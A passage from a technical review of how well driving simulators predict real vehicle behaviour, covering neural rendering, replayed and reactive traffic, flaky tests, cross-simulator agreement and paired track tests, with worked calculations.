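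The translators' benefits also depended on the task. Lambertenghi and Stocco found that three of the six translators made steering errors statistically indistinguishable from those on real images, but only the most fully trained CycleGAN did so for the detector's errors. They also measured how far each network's attention missed the objects relevant to its task, either vehicles or the road; the Volvo students had judged this by eye. No existing pairwise score tracked this attention error in both tasks. The experiment used only still images and neither network drove a car, so it does not establish that the new score predicts lane departures.

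### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

Neural rendering starts from a recorded drive instead of a hand-built scene. In one widely used method, 3D Gaussian splatting, a program represents the street as a very large number of soft coloured blobs. It adjusts them until the blobs, drawn from the recorded camera positions, reproduce the recorded frames. The colour of a pixel is

$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$

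where $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of the $i$-th blob along the line of sight, counting from the camera. The product is the share of light that the nearer blobs let through.

A match along the recorded path does not guarantee that the blobs are in the right places. Suppose a road sign is 20 metres ahead and the reconstruction puts it at 22 metres along the same line of sight. From the recorded position, it appears at exactly the right pixel. If the policy has moved the car 2 metres to the side, the sign is off by

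$1000 \times 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{20} - \frac{1}{22}\right) \approx 9 \text{ pixels}$

or about 18 centimetres at that distance. Because the recording car was moving, its frames show the sign from several positions, which limits such errors. But a car driving straight towards an object gets little sideways view of it.

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, uses this kind of reconstruction. According to NVIDIA, it runs the policy, renderer, traffic, controller and physics as separate programs, and its first release included roughly 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim checks for collisions and lane departures using a separate ground mesh and map, not the rendered images. This makes scoring more reliable, but the images can differ from the mesh and map. If a policy brakes for a smear that appears only in the image, it is scored as if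 it had stopped for no reason.

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) illustrates the limits of checking images open loop. Three driving policies had very similar open-loop prediction errors, which the paper takes as confirmation that its reconstructed images are faithful. When one of them, UniAD, drove in closed loop, its errors became much larger at longer prediction horizons. Part of this increase could come from worse images away from the recorded path or from the policy doing badly in positions it has not learned to handle, and the comparison cannot separate these two causes.

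AlpaSim deals with the problem by limiting how far the car may stray from the recorded path. *Argus* (2026), which tests a driving policy in AlpaSim and other simulators, gives the limit as 4 metres on either side. That leaves room for one ordinary lane change, but a wide swerve round an obstacle can fail even if it is safe. In NVIDIA's experiments with OmniDreams, a collision or road departure counts only if the car is within 4 metres of the recorded path. A car that leaves the road farther from the path than that would fail under the first rule, but its departure would not count under the second.

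Such rules also need testing. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a public competition's page, reports that the scoring software had wrongly failed some drives for leaving the corridor. The organisers corrected it in October and re-evaluated all existing results. In an earlier release, some scenes could produce violations even when the car followed the recorded path. Developers can catch such faults with little effort by submitting a recorded drive as if a policy had driven it, because any failure is a false alarm if the real driver had no incident.

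### Generated video

A generative world model generates images using patterns learned from large amounts of video. OmniDreams, one such model, was trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. It receives a first image, a text description of the weather and light, its own recent frames, and a drawing of the lanes with boxes for the other road users. AlpaSim updates the drawing as the policy drives, and OmniDreams turns it into camera images.

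Waymo (2026) describes a similar system, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which produces lidar measurements as well as camera images. Its engineers can change the car's actions, the scene layout or the weather, and can create events as rare as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo says that purely reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original, but that its model stays realistic. The announcement includes videos but no measurements of this. It also does not compare the Waymo Driver's behaviour on generated and real sensor data, although Waymo has driven nearly 200 million driverless miles and should have plenty of recordings to do so.

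NVIDIA researchers took paths that policies had driven in simulation and rendered each one with both OmniDreams and NuRec, AlpaSim's standard reconstruction method. They then grouped the videos by average distance from the recorded path. Near the recorded path, the two methods' videos were about equally realistic. Further away, NuRec's Fréchet video distance (lower is more realistic) rose sharply, while OmniDreams's stayed much more stable.

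The measure compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones, rather than each image with the true view from that position, because nobody recorded that view. If OmniDreams draws a plausible hedge where the real street has a driveway, the score may hardly change. A good score is therefore good evidence that the images look like driving footage, but much weaker evidence that they show the right street. Generated video also gets worse the longer it runs. In the better of two training versions, the distance from real footage rose from 95.5 for the first five seconds of video to 268.4 for the stretch from 15 to 20 seconds.

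NVIDIA then tested whether the choice of renderer changes the results. Four policies drove 501 scenes with each renderer, OmniDreams and NuRec, and the order of their overall incident rates was the same. This supports using OmniDreams in place of NuRec for rough comparisons close to the recorded path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* goes too far in calling it direct evidence that the generator is a faithful proxy for the real world, because the reference, NuRec, is also a simulator. Both set-ups used the same traffic and physics, so the comparison would not reveal errors in those parts. Three of the four policies were also the same model with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict.

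The test also limited how often policies could replan. OmniDreams generates video in blocks, and AlpaSim has to fix the car's path for a whole block in advance, so the researchers let every policy replan only once every 533 milliseconds, with both renderers. At 20 metres per second, the car travels almost 11 metres between decisions, so an emergency stop could begin half a second late because of the test set-up rather than the policy.

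### Replayed traffic and the car behind

The easiest way to add traffic to a reconstructed scene is to move the other vehicles along their recorded paths. Their movements are realistic as long as the test car does what the recorded driver did, but they don't respond if it does something else. In an example from NVIDIA, the test car changes lanes and the vehicle next to it continues without reacting.

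Braking causes the same problem. In a hypothetical recording, a driver travels at 20 m/s and another car follows 25 metres behind at the same speed. After two seconds, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² for a crossing. The follower reacts one second later, brakes equally hard and stops 5 metres behind the first car.

The policy under test detects a pedestrian near the crossing and brakes at once, also at 4 m/s². The replayed follower still does not brake until three seconds have passed. By then the gap has shrunk by $\frac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 3^2 = 18$ metres to 7 metres, and the policy's car has slowed to 8 metres per second while the follower is still travelling at 20. Both cars now brake equally, so the gap keeps closing at 12 metres per second, and the follower hits the test car about 0.6 seconds later. A follower that reacted one second after the policy braked would have stopped 5 metres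 behind it, just as in the recording, so the collision is a false alarm that penalises the policy for caution.

*Argus* reports this effect in practice. Its policy first learned in a simulation where every road user could react. In AlpaSim, where the other vehicles replay their recordings, it scored 61.1 on one set of scenes, and vehicles behind hit it when it drove cautiously. After further training among replayed traffic, it scored 89.3. Part of the gain may be adaptation to cars that never react, but the recordings also included motorway driving at speeds missing from the first training, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. In another simulator, HUGSIM, the further training lowered the score from 75.7 to 71.2.

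Rear collisions can account for most of the measured difference in safety between two policies. In a separate AlpaSim comparison in the OmniDreams report, the driving policy Alpamayo 1.5 collided in 6.9% of runs, with rear collisions accounting for 5.3 percentage points. A new policy built from OmniDreams collided in 4.2%, with rear collisions accounting for 3.0 points. Fewer rear collisions therefore explain 2.3 points of the 2.7-point improvement. If the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, as Gao and colleagues say they do in the AlpaSim competition, much of that improvement could reflect how closely each policy matched the recorded driver's timing.

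Scorers can discount rear collisions, and *Argus* does so in training by penalising them much less than other crashes. But a scorer that ignored them completely would miss the danger of a policy that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason.

Replay can also cause false confidence. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the original car merge, the replayed vehicle will slow down at the same moment for any policy, including one that merges without signalling.

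### Traffic that reacts

Rule-based vehicles do react. A common rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a follower's acceleration to

$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$

Here $v$ is the follower's speed, $v_0$ its preferred speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ depends on a minimum distance $s_0$ and a time gap $T$, and $a$ and $b$ are the follower's usual acceleration and braking.

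This follower would avoid many false rear collisions, but it can brake harder than a real car. Suppose a policy cuts in 8 metres ahead of a follower, with both cars at the follower's preferred speed of 20 metres per second. With $s_0 = 2$ metres, $T = 1.5$ seconds and $a = 1.5$ m/s², the desired gap is 32 metres and the follower brakes at $1.5 \times (32/8)^2 = 24$ m/s². Tyres on a dry road allow only about 9 m/s². Unless the developer caps the braking and adds a reaction delay, the simulated follower will avoid a crash that could happen on a real road.

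Learned traffic models try to avoid both extremes by imitating recorded road users. NVIDIA says it plans to add such models, such as CAT-K, to AlpaSim. The choice of traffic model can change which policy scores highest. On the Odyssey benchmark, the standard version of the Argus policy came first when the other vehicles could not react, but second to the SafeDrive policy when they could.

Researchers score a traffic model by comparing its behaviour with what happened next in a recording. One simulated future is not enough for this, because a driver at a junction might reasonably have waited or gone. The benchmark in Waymo's *Sim Agents* therefore has the model produce many futures from the same starting point. It uses them to estimate how probable the recorded future is under the model, based on measures of motion, interactions between road users, and adherence to the road and map. If a quarter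 of the simulated futures have a car's speed in the same range as the recorded one, the penalty for speed is $-\ln(0.25) = 1.4$, and if only one in 32 does, the penalty is 3.5.

This method rewards variety, but a recording contains only one outcome for each situation, and it shows people responding to a human driver. A traffic model can score well against recordings and still respond badly to a policy that brakes or hesitates in ways people rarely do. Developers can partly check for this by selecting recordings in which the leading driver braked hard, then comparing how quickly real and simulated followers reacted, how hard they braked and how much of a gap remained.

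## The same test repeated and run in different simulators

A developer without a test car can still check a simulated result by repeating the test or running it in a different simulator. Neither check shows what a real car would do, but a result that changes in either check is a poor predictor of real driving.

### Why a repeated test can end differently

Many simulators give different results when the same test is repeated with the same settings, often because the policy, the renderer and the vehicle model run as separate programs whose timing varies slightly. If a steering command arrives just after the simulator has started its next step, the car responds one step late. Rounding has a smaller effect. Computers round every sum, so a physics engine that adds the same forces in a different order can get a slightly different total.

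In a closed loop, such differences can grow, because a slightly different camera image may change whether a policy brakes or overtakes when the choice is close. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) among the causes. The simulated Monza laps varied for similar reasons, even without sensor noise.

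Testers call a test flaky if its verdict changes between identical runs. To find out how common this is, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random tests ten times each in five set-ups. Three used CARLA, with its built-in driver, with the modular driving system Pylot, and with the end-to-end network Transfuser. The other two used the built-in driver of BeamNG, a simulator whose cars deform in crashes. There were 1,000 tests per set-up, except for the slow Transfuser, which got 100. The table gives the share of tests that both passed and failed at least once in ten runs:

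| Requirement | CARLA, built-in driver | CARLA, Pylot | CARLA, Transfuser | BeamNG, tests with traffic | BeamNG, empty single-lane road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6.0% | 1.2% | 40% | 66.9% | 0.9% |
| Keep clear of other vehicles | 6.6% | 6.4% | 4% | 74.4% | – |
| Keep clear of pavements and objects | 16.3% | 0% | 0% | 32.8% | – |
| Reach the destination | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 22.7% | – |

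The two BeamNG set-ups used the same simulator and driving software, yet their flakiness rates for lane keeping were 66.9% and 0.9%. Flakiness therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the kind of test. Amini and colleagues conclude that CARLA produces fewer flaky tests than BeamNG, but the driving software also differed between the two simulators, and the lane-keeping rate within CARLA ranged from 1.2% to 40%.

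More recently, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive, a simpler and faster simulator. A simulator can produce the same wrong result every time, so this doesn't show that MetaDrive is more accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues keep flakiness separate from the reality gap for this reason, though flakiness makes the gap harder to measure.

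*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and that the researchers dropped them from the dataset. Two members of Amini's team watched videos of 40 flaky tests from CARLA and found physically impossible events in only one, where the streets disappeared. In 28, every run looked like normal driving and the differences were minor, but they could be enough to decide whether the car hit another vehicle. Dropping flaky tests is risky because a test like these 28 may have found a situation that the policy only just handles, which a developer wants to know about.

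### How many repeats are enough

Suppose a test fails in 20% of runs. A developer who runs it once will see a pass four times in five. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing at least one failure in $n$ runs is

$1 - 0.8^n$

which is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. To reach 95%, the developer needs 14 runs, because $0.8^{13}$ is 0.055 and $0.8^{14}$ is 0.044. Rarer failures need many more:

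| Share of runs that fail | Chance that a single run passes | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

The rates that Amini and colleagues measured are probably too low. A test that fails in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of passing ten times in a row, in which case they would have counted it as stable.

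They also compared searches for failures that ran each test once with searches that ran it ten times and kept the worst result. With Pylot, running about 1,000 tests once each found 19 in which the car came too close to another vehicle, and running the same number of tests ten times each found 66. But the repeats took ten times as many simulations, and 10,000 different tests run once would have found about 190 failures at the same rate. A developer looking for failures therefore does better to run new tests than to repeat old ones. Repeating a test is useful when the car passed it and someone intends to rely on that result.

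Even a thousand repeats would give only the failure rate in that simulator. Some of the variation between runs comes from how busy the computer is, so there is no reason to expect it to match the variation between real drives, which comes from things like wind and tyre temperature.

Flakiness can also look like a disagreement between simulators. If a developer runs the 20% test once in each of two identical copies of one simulator, the verdicts differ with probability $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$. A developer comparing two different simulators therefore needs to repeat the test in both before attributing a difference in verdicts to the physics or the images.

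### One pedestrian detector in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested an industrial driver-assistance function in two commercial simulators, PreScan and ESI's Pro-SiVIC. The function warns the driver about pedestrians in or near the car's path but does not brake. The researchers kept the scene as plain as possible, with a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. They varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed.

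A genetic algorithm, which keeps and modifies the most dangerous tests it has found, searched for failures in each simulator. Each search took 150 minutes and returned ten scenarios, so 40 searches per simulator gave 400. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the function had not detected them.

On the totals, the simulators looked interchangeable, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator:

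| | Found in PreScan | Found in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in both | 78 | 212 |
| Violation only in PreScan | 151 | 0 |
| Violation only in Pro-SiVIC | 38 | 24 |
| Violation in neither | 133 | 164 |

Only 34% of the violations found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, but 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Overall, the two simulators' verdicts matched in 53% of the scenarios found in PreScan and 94% of those found in Pro-SiVIC. An agreement rate between the simulators therefore means little without a description of how the tests were chosen.

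Of the 151 violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other. Those differences come from how the simulators move cars and people. The other 45 cases still had a near miss or collision, but the function detected the pedestrian. Differences in the sensor models or in the pedestrians' clothing and running style may explain this.

An engineer looking for the cause of the failures would also have reached different conclusions depending on the simulator. In PreScan, most violations happened when the car was going faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. Every scenario at 72 km/h or more was a violation in both simulators, which was the only pattern they shared. This is the most useful result for the developer because it doesn't depend on which of the two simulators is used.

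The connection to Pro-SiVIC was asynchronous, and about one message in five was lost. Messages normally came every 40 milliseconds, so a loss left the function without new data for 80 milliseconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels 1.6 metres in that time. Borg and colleagues therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. This removes the effect of an occasional lost message, but it would also count a scenario that fails in 20% of runs as a pass.

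### Agreement on passes and agreement on failures

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired detailed simulators with simple, fast ones. They ran the driving system Autoware Mini in CARLA and in a simulator without simulated sensors, and the motion planner FrenetiX in BeamNG and in the two-dimensional CommonRoad. Across 592 scenarios, the paired simulators' verdicts matched 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

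In nearly all the scenarios where the two simulators agreed, both reported a pass. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. At least twelve times as many scenarios had a failure in only one simulator, usually the detailed one.

To save time, the researchers trained a classifier to predict when the simple and detailed simulators would give the same verdict, and ran only the other scenarios in the detailed one. In the same time, this found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone. However, when they reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in CARLA and 16% in BeamNG, so the method is unsuitable for certifying passes.

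"Confirmed" here means confirmed in the detailed simulator, which has its own errors. The researchers advanced CARLA in steps of 0.15 seconds, so a car at 10 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in one step. In the emergency-braking test, the car failed if it came within one metre of the pedestrian while moving.

### Using two simulators to predict a third

Combining simulators that have different faults might cancel some of them out. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tried this with BeamNG and the Unity-based Udacity simulator, a pair they called digital siblings. They wanted to predict when a lane-keeping network would leave the road in a third simulator, the digital twin of a 1:16 scale electric car called the Donkey Car.

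They generated 10,260 test roads and grouped them by number of bends and sharpest curvature. For each group, they multiplied the share of failures in BeamNG by the share in Udacity to get a combined failure probability. If the car fails on half the roads in one simulator and all of them in the other, the combined probability is 0.5. If it never fails in one simulator, the combined probability is zero, even if it always fails in the other.

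They tested three networks, each trained once on plain simulator images and once on images translated to look real. In four of the six cases, the combined value correlated better with failures in the twin than either simulator did alone. The gain over the better simulator was small, though. The correlation averaged 0.55 for the combination, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. Combining them mainly protects a developer from choosing the worse simulator, since developers usually don't know in advance which is better.

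Multiplying the probabilities also reduces false alarms at the risk of missing real failures. On roads with three bends and a certain curvature, the car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG or the twin, and the combination correctly removed this false alarm. It would remove a real failure in the same way if only one of the simulators could reproduce it. A developer who worries more about missing real failures than about false alarms should investigate a failure in either simulator.

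In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) combined simulators during the search for failures. Their program, MultiSim, runs every new road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car drives badly in both. The researchers called a failure valid if it also happened in all five reruns in a simulator that the search had not used. Across three lane-keeping networks, 70% of the MultiSim failures they checked were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for single-simulator searches.

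The comparison with single simulators is less favourable to MultiSim than it looks. To count as valid, a failure found by a single-simulator search had to recur in two other simulators, while a failure found by MultiSim had to recur in only one. If 70% of failures recurred in each extra simulator independently, 49% would recur in both, so the stricter check could account for the whole difference. For the steering network DAVE-2, single-simulator searches found about as many valid failures in six hours as the best MultiSim pair.

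The results also varied greatly between pairs. With BeamNG and Donkey Car, 99% of DAVE-2's failures were valid, compared with only 26% for TCP, a network that also receives planned waypoints. These failures were checked in Udacity, where Sorokin and colleagues (2025) noticed that the car steered less sharply than in the other simulators. A car that can't turn tightly will leave the lane on many difficult roads, so many failures will be confirmed whether or not the network is at fault. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to report how often the car failed in Udacity on roads where it had passed in both other simulators.

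### When every simulator makes the same mistake

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assume that a failure seen in all three simulators is a true defect in the driving software. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but shared failures are good evidence about real driving only if the simulators' errors are independent, and they often aren't.

Suppose each simulator misses 20% of real failures. If the misses are independent, two simulators both miss 4% and four all miss 0.16%. But if half of each simulator's misses come from something they all leave out, such as spray from the car ahead, two simulators both miss about 11% and four all miss about 10%, so adding more simulators of the same kind hardly helps.

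A fair comparison makes this problem worse, because researchers have to give every simulator the same test. For both the digital siblings and MultiSim, they matched the scenery, using clean lane markings on asphalt, with flat green grass around the road. Borg and colleagues removed shadows from PreScan. If a network fails when a tree's shadow crosses a lane marking, it will still appear to drive well in all of these simulators. Similarly, a developer who loads one map with the wrong banking into several tools gives them all the same error. Sharing a game engine seems to matter less than one might think. The Donkey Car twin and Udacity both run on Unity, but in five of the six digital-sibling cases the twin's failures correlated better with those in BeamNG than with those in Udacity.

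Agreement between simulators can reduce the risk of errors specific to one of them, but not the risk of errors they all share. If repeated runs of the same scenario, under the same criterion, give clearly different failure rates in two simulators, at least one of them is wrong about that scenario. The comparison doesn't show which one, and neither does a majority vote among three simulators.

Disagreements between simulators are still useful for choosing what to test on a track. In the MultiSim experiments, the predicted disagreements were on roads between the kinds the car passed and the kinds it failed, where small modelling errors can change the result. A developer who tested only those roads with a real car would miss any error common to all the simulators, so the track tests also need to include some scenarios on which the simulators agree.

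## The same test in simulation and on a physical vehicle

In a paired test, engineers run one scenario in simulation and on a physical vehicle, and apply the same criterion to both. This is the most direct evidence available, because it compares the simulator's verdict with the one it is supposed to predict. Each pair falls into one of four cells:

| | Vehicle passes | Vehicle fails |
|---|---|---|
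| Simulation passes | $a$ | $b$ (false confidence) |
| Simulation fails | $c$ (false alarm) | $d$ |

Each row gives an error rate:

$\text{false-confidence rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{c}{c+d}$

The false-confidence rate is the share of simulated passes that fail on the vehicle, and the false-alarm rate is the share of simulated failures that pass on the vehicle. In the earlier invented set of 100 scenarios, with $a = 80$, $b = 10$, $c = 5$ and $d = 5$, the false-confidence rate is 11% and the false-alarm rate is 50%.

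A developer may also want to know what share of real failures the simulator misses, which is $b/(b+d)$, or 67% in the example. But this figure depends on how the engineers choose which tests to run on the vehicle. Suppose they can run only 20 vehicle tests and pick ten simulated passes and ten simulated failures at random. They should expect about 1.1 real failures among the passes and 5 among the failures, so the simulator would seem to miss only 18% of real failures. The two rates defined above would still be correct on average.

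### A model car and its Unity twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran 321 pairs of runs, one with a physical Donkey Car and one with a Unity copy of it. The Donkey Car is the 1:16 scale model whose twin appeared in the digital-siblings experiments. The track was a closed loop 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends, one left-hand bend and no traffic. They put a photograph of the real track into Unity and matched the simulated camera's field of view, height and frame rate to those of the real camera. One of three steering networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur or Epoch) drove the car at up to 1.4 metres per second.

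The simulator gives its car's exact position, but the real car recorded only images, steering and throttle. The researchers therefore trained another network to estimate the real car's lateral position from the camera image. They trained it on simulated images with known positions, which they had altered with CycleGAN to look real. On real images taken at known positions, the estimates were off by 2.3 centimetres on average, or 4% of the track's width.

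Each network first drove 50 normal laps without leaving the track. The distributions of steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality. The distributions of lateral position did differ for all three networks, and the real car corrected its path more sharply and more often.

These two results are compatible. A distribution shows how often each steering angle occurs, which on a fixed track depends mostly on the bends. If a car makes every steering movement a tenth of a second late, the distribution stays the same, but at 1.4 metres per second the car starts each turn 14 centimetres late. A developer who compared only steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. But the difference in position ranged from negligible for Epoch to large for Chauffeur, and some of it may come from the network that estimated the real car's position.

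### Corrupted images

To provoke failures, Stocco and colleagues altered the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 kinds of digital corruption, such as noise, blur, artificial fog and changed brightness, each at five strengths. With three networks, this gave 285 configurations, each driven for one lap in simulation and one on the real track. Another 36 configurations used adversarial attacks, for a total of 642 runs.

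The researchers scored each lap from 0, for staying on the track throughout, to 15, for leaving it in the first sector and not recovering. A car that left the track but recovered got a score in between. Under the image corruptions, the real and simulated cars got the same score in 165 of the 285 configurations (58%). The real car did worse in 76 (27%) and the simulated car in 44 (15%).

If any departure from the track counts as a failure, the published counts give an approximate verdict table:

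| | Real car passed | Real car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passed | 61 | 25 |
| Simulated car failed | about 18 | about 181 |

The bottom row is approximate because Stocco and colleagues give the number of simulated passes as 88 in one place and 86 in another. With 86, the false-confidence rate is 25/86, or 29%, and the false-alarm rate is about 9%. The verdicts agreed in about 85% of the pairs, but mostly because so many corruptions were strong enough to make the network fail in both environments. Milder corruptions would have produced more passes, and simulated passes were much less reliable than simulated failures.

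The errors also depended on the kind of corruption. These are totals for the three networks:

| Corruption | Configurations | Passed in simulation | Passed on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The network coped much worse with changes to brightness, contrast and colour on the real car than in simulation. The light in the real room may already have varied, which would have left the network less able to tolerate further changes. The "weather" tests added digital fog, frost, snow and rain to images from an indoor track, so they did not test the effects of wet tyres or drops on a lens.

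### Predicting which passes are false

Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to tell which of the 86 tests passed in simulation would fail on the real car. While the network drove in simulation, they ran it 64 times on each image with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much its steering commands varied. They treated large variation as a sign that the network was uncertain. They then asked what would happen if a developer repeated on the real car only the tests with above-median uncertainty.

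This would select 42 tests, of which 21 failed on the real car. Of the 44 tests it would skip, only four failed. The measure is therefore useful for deciding what to test first, but less useful for deciding what to leave out, because all four missed failures were severe ones in which the car left the track for good. Stocco and colleagues describe the loss as 5%, which is four out of all 86 tests. But only 21 of the 86 tests failed severely, so the method missed 19% of those failures. They also estimate that it saves about 13 hours, but at their stated five minutes per test, skipping 44 tests would save less than four hours.

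In the adversarial tests, the researchers added a fixed pattern to every image to push the network's steering to one side. The simulated and physical cars scored the same in 20 of the 36 configurations, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16. Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. But the simulated car passed only four of the 36 tests, all with the same network. Even if the physical car failed 30% of the tests that the simulated car passed, there would be a 24% chance of seeing no such failure in four passes.

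### Six networks instead of three

The study's biggest problem is that it used different policies in the simulator and on the real car. Stocco and colleagues trained six networks, two of each design. In each pair, one network was trained on simulated images and drove in the simulator, and the other was trained on real driving and drove the real car. The results therefore compare two networks of the same design, but a developer wants to know about one network that drives in both places.

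This could make the 29% too high or too low. Two networks trained on different laps can have different weaknesses, which would add disagreements unrelated to the simulator. But no network had to drive on a kind of image it had not been trained on, which is often the main difficulty when a policy trained on real images is tested in a simulator. Each configuration also drove only one lap in each environment, so some disagreements may be due to chance.

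### One policy in four arrangements

In 2025 experiments with a similar model car, Lambertenghi and colleagues ran two policies in all four arrangements described earlier, from pure simulation to fully real driving. The policies were an end-to-end steering network trained on real images from one room and a modular policy that used a depth sensor to find obstacles.

Each scenario had two obstacles. In the easy one, both stood on straight sections where the car could see them early. In the hard one, the first stood on a bend and the second just after it. The third scenario was in a different room, with another track, floor colour and background. The car failed if it hit an obstacle or left the lane. The table gives failures out of the number of runs:

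| Policy and scenario | Real driving | Simulation | Real car, simulated images | Real car, mixed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3/3 | 0/3 | – | 3/3 |
| Modular, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, hard | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, new room | 0/3 | 0/3 | – | 0/3 |

The same network in the same simulator produced false alarms in the hard scenario and false confidence in the new room. A developer could not fix this by tightening or loosening the pass criterion, because either change would make one of the two errors worse.

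The arrangements also help to locate the causes of the mismatches. In the hard scenario, the end-to-end network still failed every run when a real car replaced the simulated one, but it stopped failing when real images replaced the simulated ones, so the simulated images caused the false alarm. In the new room, the real failures probably came from the unfamiliar surroundings, which the simulator did not reproduce well enough to confuse the network.

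Lambertenghi and colleagues repeated the hard scenario with the modular policy, this time giving its planner the exact obstacle positions. The policy then passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its earlier real-world failures came from detecting the obstacles, because the simulated depth sensor was more accurate than the real one. The largest distance between the simulated and real paths, matched in order from start to finish, also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

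The simulated car's motion was inaccurate as well. Given the same left-turn commands, its turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, but in right turns it was only 0.16 metres smaller. An error of this size could easily change a test's result on a narrower track. On this track, the policies could correct their course as they drove, and the perception errors mattered more.

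When the real car drove on simulated images, its motion almost perfectly matched its motion in the real test, as expected, because both tests used the same car. The good results with mixed images also need caution, because those images came from a real camera in the real room and only the obstacles were virtual. The results show that the researchers could insert obstacles convincingly, but a developer would still need access to the room.

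Most of these comparisons rest on a handful of runs. If the modular policy had the same failure rate in simulation and reality, a split at least as uneven as 0/8 against 4/8 would still occur about 8% of the time. The end-to-end network's split of 5/5 against 0/5 is much stronger evidence of a difference, since the corresponding probability is less than 1%. For the easy and hard scenarios, the researchers repeated the real drives until at least four had succeeded, so the number of runs depended partly on the results.

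Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the differences. They expect similar problems, though of a different magnitude, with better simulators and full-size cars. The choice of tests also matters. Both policies passed the easy scenario in every arrangement, so a study limited to such scenarios would have shown perfect agreement.

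### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, paired simulated tests with tests of a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ. The car ran Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's open-source driving system. The simulated runs used Rong and colleagues' simulator, with its virtual copy of the GoMentum test site made from laser scans and photographs. Apollo also drove in the simulated runs, so these pairs don't have the problem of the earlier model-car study.

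In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, the distance walked before stopping, and the length of the hesitation. They simulated 1,294 combinations and counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of runs were unsafe.

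For the track, they picked two scenarios that were unsafe in simulation, three that were marginally safe and two that were clearly safe. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. They ran each scenario two to five times, for a total of 23 runs:

| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in simulation (5 scenarios) | 14 | 1 |
| Unsafe in simulation (2 scenarios) | 3 | 5 |

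The false-confidence rate was 1 in 15, or 7% (95% interval roughly 0.2% to 32%), and the false-alarm rate was 3 in 8, or 38% (roughly 9% to 76%). These intervals are very wide, and they should be wider still because they were calculated as if repeated runs of one scenario were independent.

This is a good result for finding failures, because both scenarios that were unsafe in simulation also led to unsafe driving on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. An engineer with limited track time would do better to start with such scenarios than with ones that were safe in simulation.

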